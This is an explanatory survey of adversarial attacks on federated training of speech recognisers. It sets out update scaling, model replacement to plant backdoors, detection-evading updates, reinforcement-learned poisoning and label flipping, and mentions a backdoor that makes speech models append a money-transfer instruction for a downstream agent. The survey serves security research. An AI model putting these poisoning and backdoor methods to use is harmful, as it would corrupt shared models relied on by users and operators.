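# Adversarial attacks on federated learning for automatic speech recognition

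## How does federated training of a speech recogniser work, and where can an attacker act?

Automatic speech recognition converts speech into text, as in phone dictation, captions in video calls and spoken commands to an assistant. Modern recognisers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training tunes these weights on recordings paired with transcripts. Companies have usually gathered the recordings on their own servers, but federated learning, which dates from 2016, leaves them where they are. Each participating device or institution (a client) trains a copy of the model on its own speech and sends a server only the resulting change in the weights (its update). The server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it to the clients.

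This keeps the recordings private, but it also prevents the server from inspecting them. The server cannot directly check whether a transcript is correct, whether a recording is genuine, or whether a client did any training at all. Adversarial attacks on federated learning exploit this to distort the shared model. Few researchers have attacked federated models that transcribe continuous speech, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks such as keyword or speaker recognition, from centrally trained recognisers, and from federated image models.

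### From a recording to an update

Suppose someone dictates a three-second message to a phone. At 16,000 samples a second, the recording is a list of 48,000 numbers. *Privacy-Enhancing Federated Child Speech Recognition Using Machine Learning* (Lin, 2026) trained a recogniser of children's speech on recordings at this rate. Software usually converts the list into a spectrogram, a grid of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (Pelikan, Azam and colleagues, 2023) cut the sound into 25-millisecond windows starting 10 milliseconds apart and computed 80 values for each window, on a scale that spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does. With these settings, the three-second message becomes 298 columns of 80 numbers.

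The training program next computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's output is from the transcript. The transcript gives the words but not when the speaker said them, and connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is a loss that works without those times. For every column, the network gives a probability to each letter or piece of a word, and to a "blank" that stands for nothing new. A path picks one of these symbols for each column. To turn a path into text, the program merges adjacent repeats and then drops the blanks, so "n n o", "n o o" and "n blank o" all become "no". CTC adds up the probabilities of all the paths that give the correct transcript, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that sum.

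For example, suppose there are three columns, and the probabilities of n, o and blank are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in the first, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 in the second, and 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the third. Five paths give "no". Their probabilities add up to 0.661, so the loss is 0.41; a network that was certain of the right answer would have a loss of zero. In *End-to-End Speech Recognition from Federated Acoustic Models*, Gao, Parcollet and colleagues (2021) combined CTC with a second loss, which penalises a decoder for each wrong piece of the transcript as it writes the text in order. They included CTC because it helps early in training, when the decoder hasn't yet learned which part of the sound matches which part of the text.

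The program computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss. It then changes the weights by a small step, $w \leftarrow w - \eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the step size. It repeats this over the client's recordings, often going through them several times. The update is the difference between the final weights and the weights the client received. The calculation does not check whether a transcript matches its recording, so if the phone has stored the sound of "no" with the transcript "yes", training moves the model towards transcribing that sound as "yes".

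### One round, and the average at the end of it

A round begins when the server picks some of the clients and sends them the current model. They train it and return their results. The standard way to combine these, federated averaging (FedAvg), weights each client by the amount of data it holds:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2 + \dots + n_K w_K}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of clients in the round, $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$, and $w_k$ is that client's model after local training. A client's share of the average is its own count divided by the total. Since the shares add up to one, the new model equals the old model plus the weighted average of the updates. (Gao and colleagues print a minus sign at this step, which by their own definition of the update would push the model the wrong way; it is presumably a slip of notation.)

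In this example, one weight in the shared model starts a round at 0.50. Client A has 60 recordings and returns 0.56, client B has 30 and returns 0.47, and client C has 10 and returns 0.90. The server averages these values in proportion to the number of recordings, so the new value is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 0.90, or 0.567. Client C holds only a tenth of the data but moves the weight further than client A does, because averaging doesn't limit the size of a client's change. C can also lie about its number of recordings, since only the client can count them. If it claims 100, the new value is 0.725. The server could instead ignore the counts and weight all clients equally. *Federated Learning of Large ASR Models in the Real World* (Xiao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents this option alongside the weighted average. The false count then has no effect, but C's value makes up a third of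 the average despite its ten recordings, and the new value is still 0.64.

### Word error rate, and what it misses

Researchers score a recogniser by its word error rate. In the usual form, as in *Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR* (2026), it is

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the words that the recogniser substituted, deleted and inserted, and $N$ is the number of words in the correct transcript. Take the sentence "do not send the money to anna today", which has eight words, and the output "do send the money to hannah today please". One word is missing, one is wrong and one is extra, so the rate is 3/8, or 37.5 percent. Because insertions count, the rate can pass 100 percent.

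If the recogniser had lost only the "not", the word error rate would be 12.5 percent, and the message would mean the opposite of what the speaker said. An attacker may aim for general degradation or for a chosen error such as this one. General degradation makes the model worse for everybody and raises the word error rate on any decent test set. A chosen error changes particular outputs in a way the attacker wants. It is measured by the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that produce the intended output. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) covers a range of chosen errors, though none of its experiments were federated. It trained speech models to respond to one target speaker by printing "I am hacked", by adding or removing "not", or by appending an instruction to transfer 5,000 dollars, which a downstream software agent might then carry out. If such an attack affects only one voice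 among thousands, the average word error rate will hardly change.

### Why speech clients differ so much

Speech data differ in distribution from client to client. Each phone has its own microphone, is used in different rooms, and mostly records one voice with one accent and a favourite set of words. Such data are called non-IID, short for "not independent and identically distributed". Much of the theory of federated learning is simplest when every client's data instead look like a random draw from one common pool.

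Gao and colleagues compared how much recordings vary between speakers in two public collections. LibriSpeech contains audiobook readings recorded in good conditions, while Common Voice contains sentences that volunteers recorded on their own phones and computers. The estimated signal-to-noise ratio had a standard deviation across speakers of 18.5 in Common Voice and 10.3 in LibriSpeech. One measure that reflects the microphone had a far heavier tail in Common Voice, so many clients there are outliers. When the researchers grouped recordings by the sound of the voice, the groups also matched the true speakers less well in Common Voice (a purity of 0.62 against 0.77), apparently because background and equipment mask the voice. Speakers differ even more when some have disordered speech. In *Towards Personalized Federated Learning for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026), even a centrally trained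 system with an adapter for each speaker had a word error rate of 59.5 percent on the least intelligible group and 6.3 percent on the most intelligible.

This variety makes malicious updates harder to spot. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, argue that non-IID data make poisoning easier because skewed local updates are normal and an adversary can exploit the skew. An honest client with a rare accent and a cheap microphone will also send an unusual update, so a server that rejects all unusual updates will lose that speaker's contribution.

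Gao and colleagues then trained a recogniser on the French and Italian parts of Common Voice, dividing the data in three ways. In the first, ten clients represented institutions, each with a similar amount of speech and no speakers in common. In the second, 2,036 French clients represented devices shared by two people. In the third, each speaker was a client, giving 4,095 clients in French and 649 in Italian, most with very little speech. All ten institutions took part in every round, while in the larger settings the server drew 100 clients at a time. The recogniser did worse when the server drew fewer clients per round, which the researchers attribute to very noisy clients, since these distort an average more when it includes few clients.

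They also compared FedAvg with two other ways of setting a client's share $\alpha_k$ of the average. One uses the client's training loss $\mathcal{L}_k$, the other its word error rate as a fraction:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{-\mathcal{L}_k}}{\sum_j e^{-\mathcal{L}_j}} \qquad\qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{\,1-\text{wer}_k}}{\sum_j e^{\,1-\text{wer}_j}}$$

Both give less weight to clients whose models perform badly, and neither accounts for how much data a client has. The word error rates (%) on a central test set were as follows:

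| Clients | Weighted by data size | Weighted by loss | Weighted by word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, 10 | 21.26 | 21.10 | 20.99 |
| French, 2,036 | 22.83 | 22.67 | 22.42 |
| French, 4,095 | 23.24 | 23.16 | 22.82 |
| Italian, 10 | 20.97 | 20.86 | 19.98 |
| Italian, 649 | 24.32 | 24.23 | 23.86 |

Central training on all the data reached a word error rate of 20.18 percent in French and 17.40 percent in Italian. Weighting clients by word error rate gave the best federated result in every comparison, but by less than a percentage point. The number of clients and the way the speech is divided among them matter more. The federated results also depend on central training. Federated training from scratch failed, with word error rates above 100 percent, so Gao and colleagues first trained the model centrally on half the data, and after each round the server trained it a little more on a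 held-out batch. An attacker in this setting has to counteract the server's repeated training on clean speech.

Who computes the scores matters for security. Each client computes the loss during its own training, so the server has to trust the value the client reports. For the word error rate, Gao and colleagues refer to "the validation set" without specifying who holds it, though elsewhere they allow for one on each client or one at the server. If the clients measure the word error rate, they can report false values.

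How much influence a client gains by lying depends on the weighting rule. Suppose one of 100 clients is dishonest. Under FedAvg, if the 99 honest clients have ten recordings each and the dishonest one claims a thousand, its share of the average is about half. Under weighting by word error rate, if the honest clients report 50 percent and the dishonest one claims zero, its share rises from 1 percent to only 1.6 percent. Weighting by loss falls between these cases, and the effect depends on the stage of training. Claiming a loss of zero gives the client a 2.7 percent share when the honest losses are 1, and 17 percent when they are 3. A server can avoid relying on clients' claims by measuring word error rate itself on its own recordings. This would also slightly reduce the influence of a client whose model had become worse in general, but not of one that plants a single chosen error and leaves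 the rest of the model working well.

### How well it works now, and who uses it

Results have improved since 2021, mainly because researchers now start from large pretrained models and often train only small added parts of them. In *SpeechLLM Meets Federated Learning for End-to-End ASR*, Ali, Falavigna and Brutti (2026) joined a speech encoder to a small language model, made each speaker a client, and had 30 percent of the clients train in each of 100 rounds. The federated model reached a word error rate of 6.4 percent on English audiobooks, against 6.1 for central training, and about 22 percent on Italian, against 20.1. Federated training did not converge when they trained all the speech encoder's weights instead. Pelikan and colleagues (revised 2025) came within 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points of central training in English, French and German, also with one simulated client per speaker. Lin's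 federated model of children's speech reached 9.17 percent, against 9.08 for central training, but with only two clients and without the noise used for differential privacy, which raised the error considerably when added.

Federated training is harder with more languages. In *Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs*, Luque, Sant and López (2026) trained on 316 speakers of eight languages, with one speaker per client. With one pair of encoder and language model, the word error rate was 14.2 percent, against 7.2 for central training. Their best federated system had 11.7 percent, against 6.6 for its central counterpart. The error rate for Polish, which had a single client, rose from 11 percent to 27. Non-IID data may not fully explain the gap, because the error only fell to 12.8 percent when they distributed the recordings at random so that every client had a mixture, though that run had 9 rounds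 and the other had 40. They suspect that clients which adapt the encoder to their own voices send changes that largely cancel when averaged. If they are right, defenders should worry, because changes from several malicious clients pushing in the same direction would not cancel.

Most documented deployments are at Google. According to *Learn how Gboard gets better*, a help page for Google's phone keyboard, federated learning is on by default and contributes to both speech and typing models. It runs only while the phone is charging, on Wi-Fi and idle. Google also states that it still trains most of its speech models conventionally, on recordings it has collected. Google's assistant uses federated learning to tune the detection of "Hey Google", but this keyword detector does not transcribe speech.

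The most detailed account of federated transcription on real phones comes from Xiao and colleagues at Google. They trained a recogniser with 130 million parameters on users' corrections to dictated text, using 128 phones per round and two examples per phone. If the phone writes "covert" and the user changes it to "covid", the corrected text becomes the label. On utterances with such words, the error rate fell from 17.5 to 14.9 percent, while the general word error rate stayed at 4.4 percent. Part of the gain came from a weighting rule that favours rare words and words the old model got wrong. In their algorithm, each phone computes its own weight.

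Apple's system has developed in the same way. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026), it led to models that Siri uses for personalised speech recognition. *Training Large-Vocabulary Neural Language Models by Private Federated Learning for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2022) describes training the language model of an assistant's recogniser on 500,000 simulated devices and then replicating the results on real ones. *Toward provably private learning* also describes a newer design that uses trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that outsiders cannot read. This design is meant partly to overcome the limits of computing gradients on phones. If the phone no longer computes gradients, a malicious client has no update to forge, but it can still supply false recordings.

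### Four points of attack

An attacker can interfere with the model update, the data on a client, the sound around a client's microphone, or the input to the finished model. Other attacks extract speaker information by reading the model without altering it. *Privacy Attacks for Automatic Speech Recognition Acoustic Models* (Tomashenko, Mdhaffar and colleagues, 2021) describes one that matched clients' models to speakers with an error rate of 1 to 2 percent.

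Altering the update gives the attacker the most freedom. The attacker must control the software on at least one client or be able to pose as a client, but needs no recordings, since any numbers can be written into the update. The most useful knowledge is the current model, which the server sends out. The attacker usually has to guess how the server combines updates and what the honest clients will send, and both matter for making a strong update that does not stand out. A client's opportunity to influence the model varies widely. Each of Gao and colleagues' ten institutions takes part in every round and contributes about a tenth of the averaged update. Each of their 4,095 phones takes part in about one round in 41, as one of a hundred clients. A crude update may be enough to degrade the model generally if the server does not check update sizes. Causing a chosen error takes more care, because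 the rest of the model has to keep working.

An attacker who cannot alter the training software can corrupt the training data instead. This requires control of a client's recordings or transcripts, which is easy to get on the attacker's own phone. *VenoMave* (2020), a study of poisoned training recordings for speech recognition, points out that a participant in federated learning fully controls its own data. In central training, poisoned recordings may have to keep correct transcripts in case somebody checks them, but in federated training nobody can. In a system like that of Xiao and colleagues, the attacker would dictate a word and "correct" it to the wrong one. The phones in that system filter out implausible corrections, for instance by the difference in word length, but the filter is meant to catch clumsy edits and the researchers did not test it against deliberate ones. The attacker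 needs to know very little to attach false transcripts, but having the model or a similar one helps in designing recordings that sound right and still mislead the training. An attacker who only corrupts data cannot make the update larger than ordinary training on those recordings would.

An attacker can act through the sound around the microphone without access to any client. The attacker controls a loudspeaker, or gets a signal to the microphone in some other way, while the device's owner remains honest. But the attacker has to know more about the circumstances: when the device records, whether those recordings are used for training, and where their transcripts come from. If a phone trains at night on what its owner dictated during the day, the attacker's sound must be present during the dictation. The attacker also cannot set the transcript directly, and so can only indirectly influence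 what the model learns, even when using reinforcement learning (trial and error towards a reward) to choose the sounds.

The last point of attack comes after training, when the attacker changes a recording instead of the model's weights. An adversarial example is a recording altered slightly, within a limit called the perturbation budget, so that the finished model gets it wrong. The attacker must control the audio that reaches the recogniser, either as a file or through the air. Usually the attacker chooses the error, and it affects only that recording. An outsider who attacks a company's recogniser often has to rely on its outputs alone or develop the attack on a different model. A participant in federated training has a copy of the weights and can use it to compute the direction in which to change each audio sample, although the copy is exact only if the server deploys the same model it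 sent out for training.

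## What can a malicious client do by altering its model update?

A malicious client can send the server any list of numbers of the right length. *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022), a survey, points out that FedAvg treats contaminated updates like any others. If the server uses plain averaging, the attacker therefore only has to calculate which numbers to send. If the server checks updates, the attacker also has to make a harmful update look like an honest one.

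### Reversing and scaling

The crudest attack is sign reversal, in which a malicious client trains normally and then multiplies its update by −1. If ten clients have equal amounts of data, and nine honest ones each send a change of +0.1 for a single weight while the attacker sends −0.1, the average change is 0.08 instead of 0.1. The model still moves in the right direction, but a fifth more slowly.

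Scaling does far more damage. Suppose the attacker wants the average to be −0.5. The malicious update $x$ must satisfy

$$\frac{9 \times 0.1 + x}{10} = -0.5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = -5.9$$

That is 59 times the size of an honest update, and a server that checks update sizes will detect it immediately. If clients collude, each can send a smaller update. Two of the ten would need to send −2.9 each, and five would need to send −1.1 each.

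To get exactly −0.5, the attacker has to know what the others will send, but a rough guess often gets close. If the attacker assumes that the honest updates cancel out and sends −5.0, the average is −0.41. An attacker who only wants to ruin the model doesn't need to be precise. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) multiplied a harmful update by an arbitrarily large constant such as $10^{20}$. Under plain averaging, one such update in one round is enough to wreck the model.

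### Replacing the shared model

To plant a chosen error without spoiling the rest of the model, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, used model replacement. The attacker first trains a complete model $X$ that does its normal job well and also makes the desired mistake. The attacker then picks the update that makes the average land on $X$. In their system, the server multiplies each update by $\eta/n$ before adding it to the current model $G$, where $n$ is the total number of clients and $\eta$ is the server's step size. The malicious client therefore sends

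$$\gamma\,(X - G), \qquad \gamma = \frac{n}{\eta}$$

The sum still includes the honest updates, but they point in different directions and mostly cancel once the model has nearly finished learning. The image experiments used 100 clients, ten per round, and set $\eta$ to 1, so $\gamma$ was 100. An attacker who doesn't know $n$ or $\eta$ can raise $\gamma$ from round to round and test whether the returned model makes the mistake.

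One malicious client that altered its update in a single round raised the attack success rate to almost 100 percent, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. The effect then faded as honest clients kept training, though even a fairly weak backdoor in a word-prediction model stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. Corrupting the client's training data without scaling the update had no effect in a single round. When malicious clients could take part repeatedly, eight out of 80,000 were enough to reach a 50 percent success rate on word prediction by altering their updates. Corrupting data alone took far more clients to achieve the same effect, though the paper gives the number as 400 in its introduction and 2.5 percent of clients, about 2,000, in its results.

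Bagdasaryan and colleagues also gave the attacker ways to avoid detection. If the server only checks the size of an update and accepts anything up to $S$, the attacker scales the update to exactly $S$. Against other checks, the attacker trains $X$ on a combined loss,

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anomaly}}$$

The first term covers both the normal task and the planted mistake. The second measures how unusual the model is by the standards of the server's detector, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. This assumes the attacker knows the detector.

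*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practice, since it needs a stronger attacker and makes large changes close to the end of training. An attacker can't choose the round in which the server picks their phone, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that companies keep training models after deployment, so a malicious client that misses one late round will get others.

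### Updates that look ordinary

Honest clients' updates always differ somewhat, so an attacker can send a malicious update that falls within their normal range. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) calculates how far a malicious value can stray from the honest mean when the server uses the median (the middle value) for each weight instead of the average. In its example, 24 of 50 clients are malicious, and all 24 send the same value, on one side of the mean. If two honest clients' values lie further out on that side, 26 of the 50 values are at or beyond the attacker's, so the attacker's value becomes the median.

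"A Little Is Enough" uses the normal distribution to calculate that the attacker can shift each weight by 1.75 standard deviations. This seems too high, because the calculation treats the two honest clients the attacker needs as a share of all 50 clients, when they can only come from the 26 honest ones. Two out of 26 gives a shift of about 1.43 standard deviations.

This attack does more harm when the honest clients' changes differ more. If their changes average +0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the attacker can pull the median down to about +0.03, and the model still learns. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the median falls to −0.19, which reverses the direction of the update. The wide spread of non-IID speech data is therefore a concern. Baruch and colleagues, however, designed the attack for clients that all draw data from one pool. They report that 20 percent of clients could cut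 the accuracy of an image classifier by 50 percent, and that the attacker could estimate the mean and spread from the malicious clients' own data.

An attacker who knows how the server combines updates can search for the most damaging update it will accept. Suppose the server in the ten-client example discards any change larger than 0.3 in either direction. It discards −5.9, so that value has no effect. It accepts −0.1, which gives an average of 0.08, and −0.3, which gives 0.06, so the attacker chooses −0.3. With this limit, one malicious client can only slow the training, but three clients sending −0.3 bring the average to −0.02 and reverse it.

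*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) made the first systematic study of such attacks and substantially raised the error rates of models trained with supposedly robust rules. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, it moves every weight against the sign of the honest average and looks for a step that gets past the rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own attack of 2021 also adapts the direction to the data and finds the largest step that passes. Both fit the same optimisation problem:

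$$\max_{u}\; \big\| \,\text{average}(\text{honest updates}) - \text{rule}(\text{copies of } u,\ \text{honest updates}) \,\big\|$$

Here $u$ is the malicious update, and the attacker estimates the honest updates by training on the malicious clients' genuine data. *Back to the Drawing Board* found the update's direction by training the model to increase its loss on correct data. It then shrank the update to the average size of the honest updates and searched for the scaling factor that did the most damage under the server's rule.

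Later attacks have defeated newer defences. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) tailored the optimisation to recent robust aggregation rules and reports breaking every rule it tested. In *PoiSAFL*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the defence. They first train a model to be wrong. They then train a second model to imitate the first while also fitting the true labels, which keeps its loss low and its predictions confident, like an honest model's. Finally, they adjust the second model's distance from the honest models. The attack lowered accuracy under all three types of defence they considered.

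Pang and colleagues attacked semi-asynchronous training, in which the server combines the updates that have arrived without waiting for slow clients. Clients then start from different versions of the model, so honest updates differ more from one another and malicious ones can deviate further without standing out. A speech system that trains on phones only while they are idle and charging would have an obvious reason to use this scheme, and would then have the same weakness.

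### Learning when and how hard to push

The attacks above choose the most harmful update for the current round. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) points out that updates chosen independently in each round can push in different directions and partly cancel over time. Li, Sun and Zheng (2022), in *Learning to Attack Federated Learning*, had already used reinforcement learning to plan over many rounds. Their method uses a simulated federation to train a policy, a rule for what to send in each situation.

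The policy's input, called the state, consists of the current shared model and the malicious clients that the server has picked for the round. Including the full model is impractical for larger networks, so for those Li and colleagues used only the weights of the last hidden layer and the number of malicious clients in the round.

The action is the update that the malicious client sends. Choosing the update's millions of numbers by trial and error would be impractical, so the policy chooses only three: how many steps to train in the harmful direction, how much to favour looking honest over doing harm, and how far to scale the result. Ordinary computation then searches for a model with a high loss whose update still points in roughly the same direction as an honest one.

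The reward is the increase in the model's loss $f$ from one attack opportunity to the next:

$$r = f(\theta_{\text{next}}) - f(\theta_{\text{now}})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Added up over the whole attack, these differences leave only the final loss minus the initial one. The policy can therefore accept a small gain in this round if it leads to a worse model at the end.

The attackers need data that resemble the honest clients' data to build the simulation, so they combine their own data with approximate training images reconstructed from the changes between successive shared models. The main experiment, on handwritten digits, had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and the server picked ten per round for 1,000 rounds. The attackers gathered data for the first 100 rounds, then attacked while continuing to improve the policy until round 400. When the server used Krum,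 a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, accuracy soon fell to about 10 percent, no better than guessing. When it used a median combined with a limit on update size, accuracy fell to around 50 percent. After one round with five malicious clients, accuracy recovered quickly under the older attacks but stayed low under the learned one.

The attack caused serious damage with eight malicious clients out of 100 but not with seven. The attackers also had to know the server's rule, its step size, the number of clients and the length of training. Reconstructing speech from averaged updates may be much harder than reconstructing small images of digits. That difficulty might not matter much, since a policy trained only on the attackers' own data also beat the older attacks.

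### How many clients would an attacker need?

In most of these experiments, the attacker controlled between 5 and 50 percent of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google Research, argue that this is unrealistic for a service that trains on phones. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25 percent of them would mean controlling about 250 million phones. They suggest an upper limit of 0.01 percent of clients for attacks that alter updates, which require breaking into the device, and 0.1 percent for attacks that corrupt data, which don't.

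Even 0.01 percent of a billion phones is 100,000. Buying them would cost 2.5 million dollars at the researchers' estimate of 25 dollars each. A botnet might be cheaper, but its operator would have to evade malware detection and keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Someone with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

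The server also picks few clients at a time. With 128 phones per round, as in Xiao and colleagues' speech system, about 1.3 percent of rounds would include a malicious phone if 0.01 percent of all phones were malicious, 12 percent if 0.1 percent were, and 72 percent if 1 percent were. *Poisoning with A Pill* (2024), which presents a method for strengthening existing attacks, found that the method strengthened them less when the server sampled clients, because malicious clients did not take part in every round.

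Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated federated learning on images and purchase records, with between 1,000 and 34,000 clients. When 0.01 percent of clients sent altered updates and the server simply averaged all updates, accuracy fell from 86.6 to 82.9 percent on small photographs and from 85.4 to 76.4 percent on purchases. For handwritten characters, they report a loss of 10 points in their introduction but about 2 in their results section. When the server used a robust rule to combine updates, most losses were below one point, even with 1 percent of clients malicious. They concluded that federated learning in production is highly robust to attacks that lower overall accuracy, and that a simple limit on update size protects it about as well as more elaborate rules.

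Their evidence for the size limit is much better than their evidence for plain averaging. They scored each attack by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, but they also report that under plain averaging, the model stops learning once the server picks a malicious client. In the handwriting experiment, the server picked 50 clients in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01 percent of clients were malicious, the server would pick the first one after about 200 rounds on average, by which time the model could have learned a good deal. The score records the peak accuracy from before the collapse, which would benefit a company only if it noticed the collapse and went back to an older copy of the model.

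Shejwalkar and colleagues' study also covers only general degradation, so its conclusion doesn't rule out targeted errors such as a dropped "not". In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment, eight clients out of 80,000 (exactly 0.01 percent) caused a chosen error half the time. Their server had no limit on update size, so the two results are compatible.

Estimates of the percentage of malicious clients among a billion phones make little sense for small federations. One malicious client is 10 percent of the ten institutions in Gao and colleagues' federation and 0.3 percent of the 316 speakers in Luque and colleagues'. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) needed one to four malicious clients out of 20 to get backdoors past 13 defences. Their attacker sees every honest update before sending its own, which a real attacker rarely could. They chose this worst case deliberately,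 as cryptographers do, and a combination of two kinds of defence withstood the attack.

For a group of hospitals training a medical dictation system, the disagreement is therefore about whether anyone could control a member's software for long enough. Shejwalkar and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their systems. They distinguish such lasting control from an ordinary data breach, in which an intruder steals information and leaves. Their argument is reasonable for outsiders but less convincing for a dishonest employee who already runs the training.

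### Can a client buy influence with a false score?

Gao and colleagues weight each client's update in proportion to $e^{\,1-\text{wer}}$, where wer is the word error rate the client reports, so a malicious client gains only a little influence by reporting a false rate. If the nine honest clients in the ten-client example report 50 percent and the malicious one reports zero, its share of the average rises from 10 to 15.5 percent, and the update it needs to bring the average to −0.5 shrinks from −5.9 to −3.8. A client that can send −3.8 can usually send −5.9 as well, so the lie helps it little.

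Reporting a false word error rate is more useful to malicious clients when the server limits the size of updates, because it increases the weight of their updates without making them larger. With a limit of 0.3, three malicious clients out of ten could move the average to −0.02 under equal weights. If all three also report a word error rate of zero, they hold 41 percent of the weight and the average is −0.07.

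The analysis so far assumes that the server rejects impossible scores. A word error rate cannot be negative, but the formula still produces a weight if a client reports one that is. A client that reports −500 percent gets 96 percent of the weight in the average. Weighting by loss has the same flaw, since a negative loss would also give a client an almost unlimited share. One line of code that rejects negative values would fix both. Xiao and colleagues' system, in which each phone computes its own weight, would need a similar limit on the weights it accepts.

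If the server measures the word error rate itself, a malicious client can't misreport it but can still scale its update. Even if the malicious model gets every word wrong and the server scores it at 100 percent, its share falls only to 6.3 percent, and the attacker can compensate by sending −9.4 instead of −5.9. The exponential formula reduces the share of bad models too little to act as a defence, so the server needs a cut-off to exclude them.

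### Would these attacks work on a speech recogniser?

The experiments described here used images, purchase records and typed text. Published tests of altered updates against a federated model that transcribes speech are hard to find, and may not exist. *VenoMave* attacked transcription by poisoning the training recordings of a spoken-digit recogniser rather than altering model updates.

Scaling should carry over easily to speech recognition, because averaging works the same way whatever the weights are for. Making the model worse in general also looks easy. A CTC network that gives "blank" the highest probability in every column produces an empty transcript, so an attacker only needs to raise that one output. This failure would be obvious, however, and the company could go back to an earlier model.

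Whether a malicious client can cause errors of its choice is less certain. An image classifier gives one label per picture, while a speech recogniser builds a word from many short stretches of sound. VenoMave treats replacing a word as a sequence of misclassifications of these stretches. An altered update would have to produce the whole sequence across different voices, speeds and rooms, without changing how similar words are transcribed.

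It's also unclear how long a planted error would last. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction model, 94 percent of the weights belonged to individual words. Of these, an honest client changed only the ones for words in its own text, so a backdoor tied to a rare phrase could last a long time. In a speech encoder, every recording passes through the same weights, so honest training would probably overwrite the error sooner. Training on clean recordings after each round, as Gao and colleagues' server did, would also help remove it. If a recogniser has a language model attached, that part may behave more like the word predictor.

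When clients train only small parts added to a pretrained speech recogniser, an attacker has fewer weights to alter. But training also starts close to a good solution, where honest clients' updates tend to cancel out and model replacement works best.

The variety among speech clients probably helps the attacker, because the more honest updates differ from one another, the further a malicious one can stray without standing out. The size of this effect needs measuring on a real recogniser. The image studies mostly create non-IID data by giving clients different mixtures of labels, which is a poor stand-in for differences in voice, microphone and background noise. Modest sabotage may also be hard to recognise. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company that loses a few points of accuracy may never know it could have done better. Federated training already lowers accuracy even without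 an attack, as in Luque and colleagues' multilingual experiments, so a company could easily mistake a further loss of a few points for the normal effect of keeping recordings on the device.

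## What happens when clients train on corrupted speech or false transcripts?

A client can damage the shared model by training on bad data, without changing the training program. There is little research on this. Feng, Hebbar and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning*, found relatively little work on poisoning audio data, and most of the later work also concerns centralized training.

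### Flipping labels

The simplest corruption is label flipping, which changes a recording's label but not its audio. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) studied a version on images in which each malicious client relabels all its examples of one class as another, such as every airplane as a bird. The attacker doesn't need to know the network's design, its loss function or the other clients' data. With spoken commands, a client might relabel every "yes" as "no".

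When a model already works well, a false label also produces a larger gradient than a true one. Suppose a network is given a recording of "yes" and assigns a probability of 0.95 to "yes" and 0.01 to "no". With the usual classification loss, the gradient for each word's score is the word's probability, minus 1 if that word is the label. With the true label, the gradient for "yes" is −0.05. With the label "no", the gradient for "no" is −0.99 and the gradient for "yes" is 0.95, which is 19 times as large as before and in the wrong direction. Honest clients hardly change a model that works well, so a client with flipped labels can have an outsized effect without scaling its update.

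*A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) cites an experiment on pictures of clothing in which 4 percent of clients flipped labels. The share of pictures in the attacked class that the model still recognised (its recall) fell by 10 percent. The survey adds that flipping is more likely to succeed between classes that the model already represents similarly. Among spoken commands, "no" and "go" would therefore probably be easier to flip than "no" and "seven".

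### Mai's experiment with spoken commands

Mai (2024), in *Federated Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition*, a master's thesis, tried label flipping and several kinds of audio corruption on a federated speech model. The model recognised single words. Its data, version two of the Speech Commands collection, contain around 100,000 one-second recordings with 36 labels: 35 words and background noise. Mai divided them among 40 simulated clients and trained for 20 rounds with FedAvg. Without an attack, the final accuracy was 0.85. Adding about 70,000 synthetic recordings, which cost less than two dollars to generate, raised it to 0.87. (The thesis's conclusion calls this a ten percent improvement, but its results show two points.)

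In the label-flipping attack, a malicious client replaced a set share of its labels with random other labels. With all its labels replaced, the shared model's accuracy fell from 0.79 in round 15 to below 0.23 in round 16, when the server picked that client. With 80 percent replaced, it fell from 0.81 in round 12 to below 0.71 in round 13. Label flipping lowered accuracy from about 80 to 70 percent when the synthetic recordings were added.

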